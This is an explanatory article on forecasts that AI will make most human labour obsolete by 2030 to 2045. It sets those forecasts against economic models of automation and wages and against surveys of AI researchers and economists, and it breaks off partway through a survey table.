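# Forecasts that AI will make most human labour obsolete within 10 to 20 years, and how to judge and bet on them

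## What the forecast claims and who makes it

Labour obsolescence is a hypothetical state of the economy in which machines do most of the work people are now paid to do, at lower cost, so few people can earn a living by working. Since 2025, some technologists, investors and AI researchers have predicted that this, or something close to it, will happen between 2030 and the mid-2040s. Forecasters at banks and economic institutions mostly expect far smaller effects. Goldman Sachs, for instance, expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The two groups disagree about how capable AI systems and robots will become and how quickly employers will adopt them.

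### The forecasts and their dates

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath in November 2025 that advances in AI and robotics would make working "optional" in less than 20 years, and perhaps in as few as 10 or 15, which means between 2035 and 2045 (Fortune, 2025). He compared a job in that future to a vegetable garden, which people keep for pleasure even though they could buy the vegetables. He said listeners could "play this back in 20 years" and call the prediction ridiculous, but he thought it would turn out to be true (NE Herald, *AI, robotics, and a work-free life*).

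His later remarks are hard to reconcile with that date. At a White House event in September 2026, he argued that AI would transform work and raise demand for human labour, as Hilotin reported in *Elon Musk* (2026). At an investment firm's conference that November, he predicted "universal extremely high income", but the remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* give no date or amount. The statements do not strictly contradict one another, since people could be rich enough to stop working while employers still wanted to hire them. But labour would then be scarce and well paid rather than obsolete.

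Adam Dorr, director of research at the think tank RethinkX, writes in *The Painful Truth about AI & Robotics* that by 2045 there will be "virtually nothing a human can do that a machine cannot ...", and at a tiny fraction of the cost. His main argument is about price. A robot with a lifetime cost of $10,000 that works 22 hours a day for five years works about 40,000 hours, or 25 cents an hour. No human wage in a rich country can compete with that, and Dorr expects the price to fall further once robots build robots.

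The price is probably the least doubtful part of this calculation. Even if the robot did only a tenth as much in an hour as a person, an hour's worth of human work would cost just $2.50. But if each robot needed a supervisor paid $20 an hour, an hour of robot work would cost $20.25 and the saving would disappear. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether robots can work unattended, which a cost curve doesn't show. RethinkX's *Disruption of Labor* does give figures to compare with the market. It puts the starting cost of humanoid robot labour at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025, and expects at least a tenfold improvement every eight years. At exactly that rate, the cost would reach Dorr's 25 cents between 2032 and 2038. RethinkX also expects robots to do as much total labour as people by the end of the 2030s.

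Dorr answers the usual objections to his forecast. He argues that displaced workers will not escape into new occupations, because machines will take those too. He expects partnerships between people and machines to be brief, as they were in chess, where by 2015 a program on its own could beat the strongest pairing of human and computer. Some jobs, such as politician, diplomat and coach, will survive because customers want a human being, but he says there will be too few of them to employ four billion people. He concedes a "grace period" of a few years in which robots mostly take on work too dirty, dangerous or badly paid for people to do today. He says a new technology typically displaces an old one in 15 to 20 years, and gives the example of cars, which replaced horses in most regions within about 15 years. Eberly reports in *Futurist Predicts AI Will Make Labor Obsolete in 20 Years* that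 Dorr gave the same span for human labour in a July 2025 interview.

The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gives an earlier date, 2040. He told Fortune in March 2026 that people would no longer need jobs by then, according to The News International's *Billionaire predicts world could be without jobs by 2040*. He also thinks AI could technically do around 80% of jobs by 2030. He expects professionals to work alongside "AI interns" in the short term, and automation to take over much of the routine work later. He expects the price of services that now require human expertise to fall, with education and healthcare becoming free or nearly so. To help the gains reach everyone, he proposes that the government raise capital gains tax on the rich and abolish income tax for the poor.

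Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the most extreme of these forecasts in 2025. Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed* reports that he expects artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) by 2027 and 99% unemployment by 2030. AI would first take jobs done on a computer, and humanoid robots would take physical work within five years, leaving only jobs that people prefer a human to do.

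Employment could collapse as Yampolskiy predicts without the official unemployment rate reaching his figure. That rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, and the labour force includes only people who have a job or are looking. Suppose that 60 of 100 adults work and the other 40 do not want to. If 59 of the workers lose their jobs and keep looking, unemployment is 59 out of 60, or 98%. If all 59 stop looking, the labour force shrinks to one person, who has a job, and unemployment is zero. The labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults in the labour force, would meanwhile fall from 60% to 1%.

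The most recent forecast came from Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In an interview that the non-profit Palisade Research published on 15 November 2026, he said that AI would match or beat the best human expert in almost every field by around the end of 2027. He thinks it very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become permanently unemployable" (Indulgexpress, *Will humans become permanently unemployable?*) and will live on government welfare. He expects people to lose their present jobs, move briefly into others, and then find no work left. According to Infobae's *Un investigador de Anthropic advierte* (2026), he said this would not happen within 15 months, because there are not yet enough robots for physical work. He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

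| Forecaster | What would happen | By when | Probability | Condition that others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Working is optional | 2045, perhaps 2035 to 2040 | None | None |
| Dorr | Machines do virtually everything better and far more cheaply | 2045 | None | Partly: the hourly cost of robot labour |
| Khosla | People no longer need jobs | 2040 | None | None |
| Yampolskiy | 99% unemployment | 2030 | None | The unemployment rate |
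| Lin | Almost everyone is permanently unemployable | No date; superhuman AI around the end of 2027 | "Very likely" | None |

Nobody in the table gave a probability for the claim about jobs. Lin did say "maybe 20% or something" in his interview, but he was estimating the chance that AI ends up cutting humanity out of the picture altogether. Without a probability, a forecaster who thinks obsolescence by 2045 is nearly certain can make the same statement as one who thinks it is slightly more likely than not, and no outcome will show which of them judged better.

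Several of these people also have a financial stake in the outcome. Khosla invested in OpenAI, Musk's companies develop AI and humanoid robots, and Anthropic's pay includes shares, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* points out. Romero (2025), in *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*, mocks executives who warn the public about a product they are building and selling. These financial interests are a good reason to give their unsupported claims little weight, though Dorr's cost argument can be judged on its merits. Self-interest doesn't explain everyone's position, however. Lin wants AI companies, including his employer, to slow their research to about a quarter of its present pace.

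### What "obsolete" can mean

These forecasts are hard to compare partly because they predict different things. Calling human labour "obsolete" can mean at least four things: that machines could do the work, that employers have replaced the workers, that wages no longer support a person, or that people no longer need to work.

If software in 2032 can prepare, check and file a company's books as well as its accountant can, the company may still employ her. Its bank may want a named person to sign the accounts, or its records may sit in several old systems that nobody has connected.

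Suppose that the company sorts out its records, the bank relents and she is dismissed along with most other accountants. She may find a job managing a care home at about the same salary, so her wages would still support her even though employers had replaced accountants. They would stop supporting her only if machines also filled the other jobs open to her, or if so many displaced people competed for the remaining jobs that pay fell below the cost of living.

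If pay does fall that far, she may still need to work. With no savings, shares or public support, she will take any job she can get at three dollars an hour. Whether she can stop working depends on who owns the machines and what the government does with taxes, which engineers do not decide. People can also stop needing work while wages are still high, as an accountant does today if she inherits a fortune.

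Musk's claim and Khosla's claim for 2040 are about the need to work. Khosla's figure of 80% by 2030 and Dorr's sentence about 2045 are about what machines could do, though Dorr clearly expects employers to act on the difference in cost. Yampolskiy predicts that employers will have replaced nearly everyone. Lin, the most careful of the five on this point, gives a date only for what machines will be able to do, and expects "a large gap" between when AI could replace everyone and when it does.

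*Capability* here means what AI systems and robots could do if employers chose to use them, and *deployment* means the work they actually do across the economy. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared the two in a March 2026 study, which NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable* describes. They found that language models could in theory assist with 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use at work covered 33%. Assisting with a task is much less than doing it alone, so even the 94% figure doesn't show that models have the capability needed to make human labour obsolete. AI researchers' survey answers about when machines could do every task, or fully automate every occupation, also concern capability.

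*Labour obsolescence*, from here on, means the state in which machines do most of the paid work that people did in 2026, at lower cost, so that few people can earn a living by working. The machines must be doing the work, not just able to do it. The definition refers to the work of 2026 because occupations change, and people whose old tasks are automated may move to new ones. Machines already do most of what farm labourers once did, and the labourers' descendants earn their living in other ways. If AI took over the office and factory work of 2026 but most people found decently paid jobs elsewhere, labour would not be obsolete, because people could still earn a living by working. The definition doesn't specify whether people without wages live well, so it could be met under Khosla's cheap abundance, Lin's universal welfare or mass poverty.

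### Two warnings that are not forecasts of obsolescence

Reports on this subject often group the five forecasters with Dario Amodei and Daron Acemoglu, who have said something different. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest. That would be grave, as the Great Depression is the only period on record in which American unemployment stayed above 10% for long. But at 20% unemployment, four out of five people in the labour force still have a job, so Amodei's claim, which can be checked against a published statistic, could prove entirely right without labour becoming obsolete. If unemployment is still 5% in 2030, that counts against Amodei's timing and Yampolskiy's, but Dorr's forecast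 for 2045 remains open.

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, gave a widely reported interview to the German magazine Der Spiegel in October 2026. He said that if the industry comes even close to a superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything better than any human, there will be no labour market any more, except for a few groups such as specialised engineers and entrepreneurs. He added that the threat was not immediate but could arise within ten years, according to Tatar-inform's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*. The Russian state outlet RT left the superintelligence condition out of the opening sentence of RT en Español's *La advertencia desesperada de un premio nobel sobre la IA* (2026), in which Acemoglu warns that the present development of AI will destroy the labour market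 in the next ten years.

In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. He argues that the reliability and generality needed to automate whole jobs are still far off, and that organisations absorb new technology slowly. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports the worst case he gave to the American television programme 60 Minutes, in which US unemployment could triple within a decade if governments and businesses do nothing. The rate was under 5% in 2025, so tripling would take it to below 15%.

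The warning and the estimate are consistent because the warning applies only if superintelligence arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 90% chance of ending the labour market if it does. The chance of losing the labour market by that route is then 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. A newspaper that quotes only the 90% will make this person seem to expect that outcome, when they think it unlikely.

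### Odds and break-even probability

A bet is one way to get a probability from a forecaster who has not given one. Musk said in September 2026 that he would "put serious money betting on" his forecast of more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years. The odds, meaning the amount he would stand to win for each dollar at risk, would determine how much such a bet revealed about his confidence.

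Take a bet at 4 to 1 on labour obsolescence by some agreed date. The believer loses $1 if it fails to arrive and wins $4 if it does. The *break-even probability* is the probability *p* at which the expected gain is zero:

4*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1/5, or 20%.

For any other odds, the break-even probability is the amount at risk divided by the sum of the amount at risk and the amount to be won. The believer, who risks $1 to win $4, should want this bet if he puts the probability above 20%, and the sceptic, who risks $4 to win $1, should want it if she puts it below. Both can therefore expect a profit. If the believer puts the probability at 50%, he expects to gain $1.50 on average (0.5 × $4 − 0.5 × $1), and if the sceptic puts it at 5%, she expects to gain 75 cents (0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $4).

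Accepting the bet therefore shows only that the believer probably puts the probability above 20%. To learn more, someone would have to offer him worse odds until he refused. At even money, $1 against $1, he breaks even at 50%, so someone who considers obsolescence "very likely" should still accept. This reasoning treats a dollar as equally useful to the winner whichever way the bet goes, which is a large assumption when one outcome is the end of paid work.

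## Economic theory on whether capable machines end paid work

If machines could do nearly all paid work, people might lose their jobs, keep them at higher pay, or keep them at pay too low to live on. Economists have built models of each outcome. The result depends mostly on whether there is still some work that machines can't do, and on what is scarce once labour is abundant.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

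Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard model, in which a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. The firm still needs every task done, since a carmaker can't sell a car that has a welded chassis but no brakes. As machines improve or become cheaper, firms give them more tasks.

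Automation has opposing effects on the demand for workers. Suppose a chair takes an hour to cut and an hour to finish, and a machine takes over the cutting at almost no cost. Each chair now needs one hour of human work instead of two. If the lower price leads customers to buy three times as many chairs, the workshop needs 50% more hours of human work. If they buy only 20% more chairs, it needs 40% fewer hours. Economists call the loss of cutting work the displacement effect and the extra demand for finishing work the productivity effect.

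Automation reduces overall demand for workers when a machine saves little money, or when customers don't want much more of the product. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. In the early nineteenth century, the wages and employment of hand-weavers fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. Acemoglu uses the term "so-so automation" for machines that are barely better than the workers they replace, which lead firms to cut jobs without producing much more.

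New kinds of work have made up for such losses in the past. According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that new occupations will always make up for lost work. They divide work into basic operations, such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again. A new occupation such as prompt engineering combines old operations in a new way, so once machines can do all the operations, they can also do any new occupation as soon as it appears.

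### What happens as machines multiply

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily machines can stand in for people. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms raise their use of machines relative to workers by σ%. A common way to model the whole economy is a production function in which this elasticity is constant. Let K be the quantity of machines, L the quantity of labour, A the level of technology, a the weight of machines in production, and r short for (σ − 1)/σ. Output is then

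Y = A[aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

In a competitive market, workers and machine owners each receive what their last unit adds to output. The income of machine owners divided by the income of workers is therefore

[a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^r

If σ is above 1, r is positive, so this ratio grows without limit as the number of machines grows, and the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls towards zero. If σ is below 1, r is negative, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and the labour share rises towards 100%. If σ is exactly 1, the shares do not change.

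Take an economy where workers receive 60% of income, and multiply the machines by 100 while the number of workers stays the same:

| Elasticity | Labour share afterwards | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 21 times higher | 4.6 times higher |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times higher | 6.3 times higher |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 times higher | 2.7 times higher |

The wage rises in every row, including the one where the labour share collapses, because output there grows by more than enough to make up for workers' much smaller share of it. A forecast that the labour share will fall therefore doesn't imply that people will be unable to live on their wages.

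Economists disagree about which row describes the real economy. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite one well-known estimate above 1 and another below it, and attribute the gap largely to differences in method. Both estimates are weak evidence about AI, because they lump all capital together, from office buildings to software, and come from a period when machines could do far fewer tasks. A more basic problem is that the formula holds the weight a fixed, while a machine that learns to do a human task changes that weight. If machines could do every task as well as people, the two could replace each other without limit, and more machines would no longer raise wages.

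### Bottlenecks, and when they stop protecting wages

In the bottom row of the table, even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only two-thirds, because some of the work needs people and there are no more people than before. That work is a bottleneck, and whoever can do it collects most of the gains.

The economist William Baumol described a familiar version in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as much labour as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker produces many times more. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. It slows growth because a rising share of spending goes to work that has not become more productive, but it is good for the people who do that work.

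Korinek and Suh show how this protection can fail. In their model, a machine and a person are interchangeable in any task that machines can do, and only people can do the rest. As automation advances, the machines spread over more tasks and the workers crowd into fewer. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, labour stays scarcer than machinery only as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With ten machines for every worker, each as productive as a person, the limit is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. In a simulation with this ratio, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. They reach their lowest point while machines still can't do 9% of tasks. By then so many people are competing for the remaining human work that some go back to tasks machines can do, and earn what a machine earns.

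More machines would raise the limit, to 99% with 100 machines per worker. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation takes tasks away from people compared with how fast investment makes people scarce again in the tasks they keep. Korinek and Suh's values imply that wages grow fastest if machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse if the rate stays above 18%. Their four scenarios differ in whether and how quickly the human tasks run out.

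| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Slower AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Faster AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

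When wages collapse in this model, they fall to what a machine earns for the same work. With the values used in the simulations, they drop by a little under two-thirds from their starting level, then stay flat while output grows by 18% a year. The collapse in the two AGI scenarios depends on the assumption that human work has a maximum complexity, which machines eventually reach.

Even if machines could in principle do every task, cost is a reason to expect people to keep many of them. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied computer vision and found that good accuracy can be cheap while near-perfect accuracy costs far more. Firms therefore often do best to let AI do the easy part and keep people for the rest. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11% of the labour cost of tasks that involve vision. But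 the share rises sharply when one supplier develops a system and sells it to the whole economy, which is how most firms already get their AI.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Some economists argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if machines were better at everything. They rely on *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country gains from trade with another that produces every good more efficiently. The gains depend on what each producer gives up by doing one thing rather than another.

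The economics writer Noah Smith applied the idea of comparative advantage to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He gives the example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still employs him, because typing would take time away from deals. In another example, an AI doctor's appointment is worth $1,000 and a human doctor's is worth $200. But the computing power behind the AI appointment could produce $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense for the human doctor to see the patient. If AI also makes society enormously rich, customers may readily pay $300 for a haircut.

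The argument shows that people would have something useful to do, but not what they would earn. Their wage can't exceed the price of a machine hour divided by the number of human hours it replaces. If an hour of machine time costs $0.10 and replaces ten hours of human work, no employer will pay a person more than $0.01 an hour for that work. Someone who accepts half a cent an hour will find a job, and both sides will gain from the trade, but a 12-hour day will bring in six cents.

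Smith would answer that $0.10 is the wrong price, because machine time costs whatever it could earn in its best use. If that is $500 an hour, the ceiling in the example is $50. He adds that cheaper AI doesn't change this, because a richer society spends more on the most valuable uses of AI and so bids the price up. But higher demand will keep the price high only if supply can't catch up. While machine time sells for far more than it costs to supply, manufacturers can profit by building more machines, and they will do so until the gap closes. In the doctors example, once the computing power for an appointment costs less than $800, the patient does better with the AI than with a human who works for nothing.

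Smith's conclusion therefore needs a lasting limit on AI that doesn't apply to people. Computing power is the natural candidate, since people are limited by time instead, as Econlib points out in its own version of the argument. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that cheap energy alone won't make computing power abundant. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his essay, objects that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down far from its original setting. One is that the supply of producers is fixed, as in Ricardo's example, where Portugal could not manufacture more workers to meet a rise in demand for wine.

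Smith claimed only that good jobs for everyone were possible. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote that it was in effect an argument for some limit on data centres, so that AI doesn't use up the land and energy people need.

### When computing power becomes abundant

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do every kind of work and that the total amount grows without limit. He divides work into bottlenecks, which growth cannot do without, such as producing energy and food, and "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy expands.

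In this model, machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Leaving any of it entirely to people, as a simple reading of Ricardo would suggest, would hold back the rest of the economy. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people produce, so an extra computer no longer makes a worker more productive. A worker earns at most the cost of the computing power that could replace her, which generalises the ceiling in the previous example. This ceiling also applies to supplementary work that nobody automates, because a higher wage would make automating it worthwhile. Labour's share of income tends to zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not.

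Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If a representative group of them moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods, they would produce what they used to. A competitive economy already puts everyone where they add the most, so they must add at least that much outside the zone.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production also needs land or minerals, the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The proof also uses an economy without computing power as its baseline. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain if the baseline were today's partly automated economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same under full automation as under no automation, and in both cases it is about a third of the wage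 at the start of the simulations. Workers could therefore be much worse off than they are now, even if they are no worse off than they would be without machines.

### Land, energy and wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic because he brings land and energy into the calculation. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which the AI research group published in January 2025, he treats AGI as a huge increase in the supply of workers. With W for land, or any other resource that investment cannot increase, output is

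Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

and the wage is what one more worker adds, a × Y/L. Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If factories, roads and other capital also grow by a factor of 1,000, it falls by half, and a doubling of productivity would make up for that. The immediate danger to wages is therefore that AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they need. Barnett thinks this plausible, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job.

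Land scarcity alone lowers wages much more slowly. With these exponents and no technical progress, labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage by 90%. Barnett expects technical progress to offset the pressure for many years, possibly with rising wages, but he argues that physics limits how far technology can improve, and that scarce resources will push wages down once progress slows. In earlier centuries wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce. AI workers need only energy and hardware, so they could keep working at a wage that cannot feed a person.

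In Epoch AI's article, Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. These are guesses, not results from any equation in the article, but they allow for laws that protect workers and for customers who prefer human workers. He also doesn't equate low wages with poverty. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect wages to collapse and most people to become much better off, because wages are only one source of income.

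Korinek and Suh reach a similar result about land in a different way. If a fixed resource accounts for 10% of output, wages in their business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people. But if AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after collapsing. Their paper does not model the two effects together.

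### Work that customers or laws reserve for people

Customers may insist on human labour for some services, whereas the models so far treat a machine's work as a substitute for a person's at some price. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where the public pays to watch human effort. If people spent 20% of their income on services they would accept only from humans, and the economy grew tenfold, total wages would be twice the size of the original economy. If wages make up 60% of the economy today, workers' pay would more than triple. Labour would not be obsolete, even if machines did most of the work people did in 2026.

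This reply to the pessimists is strong only if the share of spending does not fall. Restrepo doubts that this would be true for care and therapy. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". People who now say they prefer a human doctor are comparing her with current machines at current prices.

Law can reserve work for people more firmly than taste can. Licensing rules already protect some professions, and Korinek and Suh consider judges, priests and lawmakers, whose jobs society might keep human indefinitely. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. A government could also slow automation in general. In their simulation of such a policy, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost 100% of what it could have produced. Taxing the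 machines' owners and paying everyone an income would probably sacrifice much less output, though people would then live on transfers rather than wages.

### The comparison with horses

People who expect human labour to become obsolete often cite horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but were still replaced by motor vehicles. Smith accepts the example and explains it by competition for resources. Feed became cheaper over the period, but horses also needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and owners could put both to more profitable use. A horse's work still had some value, but less than the cost of its upkeep.

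The comparison with horses is a good model of wages, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that a worker's output will be worth more than the cost of feeding and housing her. But it would apply to human workers only once machines could do almost all the other tasks that displaced workers could move to, a condition people often leave out. Horses could do only a few kinds of paid work, and engines took over nearly all of them, whereas people displaced from one task have so far found others.

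The fate of horses is relevant to whether human labour becomes obsolete, but hardly relevant to whether people could live without wages. Unlike horses, people can vote, and they own the machines, though very unequally. Governments can tax the owners or limit how much land and energy AI may use, and Smith thinks most would do so before they let their citizens starve.

### The missing date

None of these models gives a reason to expect obsolescence in 2035 rather than 2075. Korinek and Suh's figures of 5 and 20 years to AGI come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that it might take that long. Restrepo's main results describe a limit that the economy approaches as time goes to infinity. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that standard models do not determine whether rapid technological change raises or lowers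 employment in the short run.

Theory does identify some of the factors that would determine the timing. Restrepo argues that one is whether computing power or knowledge of how to automate limits automation. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way, but if it is knowledge, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the wages of a whole occupation.

The growth rate of computing power alone can move the date by decades. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers, and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. To match the brains of four billion workers, computing power would have to grow between 40,000-fold and 4 million-fold, or 15 to 22 doublings. That takes 15 to 22 years at one doubling a year, and 31 to 44 years at one every two years. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, since a machine may need far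 less computing power than a brain to do the same job. Slower progress in chips could lengthen it. Thompson and colleagues report that annual performance gains in ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2018, though the parallel chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer.

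## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Economic theory gives no date for labour obsolescence, so several research groups have asked AI researchers, economists and *superforecasters* for their estimates. Superforecasters are people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that settle within a year or two. The estimates range from the 2030s into the next century, and much of that variation comes from how the questions were worded.

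### AI researchers in 2023

The largest of these surveys ran in October 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before and offered them $50 to take part. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 18,459 of the email addresses worked and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would be able to outperform human workers. Some respondents estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when *full automation of labour* (FAOL) would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that did it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told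 to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

In the pooled answers, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet the respondents put FAOL 69 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but both groups came from the same pool of researchers.

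The FAOL date has also shifted between surveys, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060, but then came forward 13 years, to 2047, in little more than a year. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon".

### How the answers became a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them named the years by which they thought the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. This difference alone moved the 50% date for HLMI from 17 years away, when people named years, to 34 years away, when they gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

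To combine the answers, they fitted a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters) to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves year by year. The average for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through all three points a respondent gives. In one example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

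The choice of average is much more important. Suppose that four people put the chance of something at 2% and a fifth puts it at 52%. The mean is 12% and the median is 2%. The real answers about FAOL look very like this, as the raw responses of the people who gave probabilities for fixed dates show:

| By | HLMI, mean | HLMI, median | FAOL, mean | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
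| 2043 | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 2063 | 55% | 50% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2073 | Not asked | Not asked | 25% | 10% |

The row for 2043 is the most useful for judging forecasts of obsolescence within 10 to 20 years. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance that machines would be able to do everything by then at 2% to 35%, depending on how the question was worded and which average is used.

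Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as the same question and pools them with equal weight. Using medians, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. Pooling is also debatable, because 2073 is a compromise between two groups who may have had different things in mind. He pools the questions because he thinks readers will remember only one number anyway. Of the first 20 articles he found that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the HLMI result and one gave both.

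### Why the two questions got such different answers

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. One possible reason is the order of the questions. The HLMI group answered the general question straight away, while the FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs such as surgery first may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

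Respondents in the HLMI group were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those in the FAOL group were not. This probably explains little of the 69-year gap, because it could have an effect that large only if respondents thought a collapse of research quite likely.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways respondents may have misread the questions. They may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may have answered the FAOL question as if it asked about adoption, despite the instruction. If the second is right, the FAOL figures are partly forecasts of deployment, and so are closer to forecasts of labour obsolescence than the HLMI figures are. But FAOL is stricter in one way, because it requires machines that can do every occupation, while labour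 would be obsolete if machines did most of the work and left people too little work to live on.

The preprint also lists the occupations that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated. The AI researchers most often named computing and mathematics, which is similar to their own work. That group received 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

### What economists expect to happen to employment

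Asking about employment directly avoids the problem of what "feasible" means. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026, when they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey and were paid for their time.

Respondents first gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. A capability counted only if AI could match a person's cost and reliability.

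| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, including the work of all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks | 14.0% |

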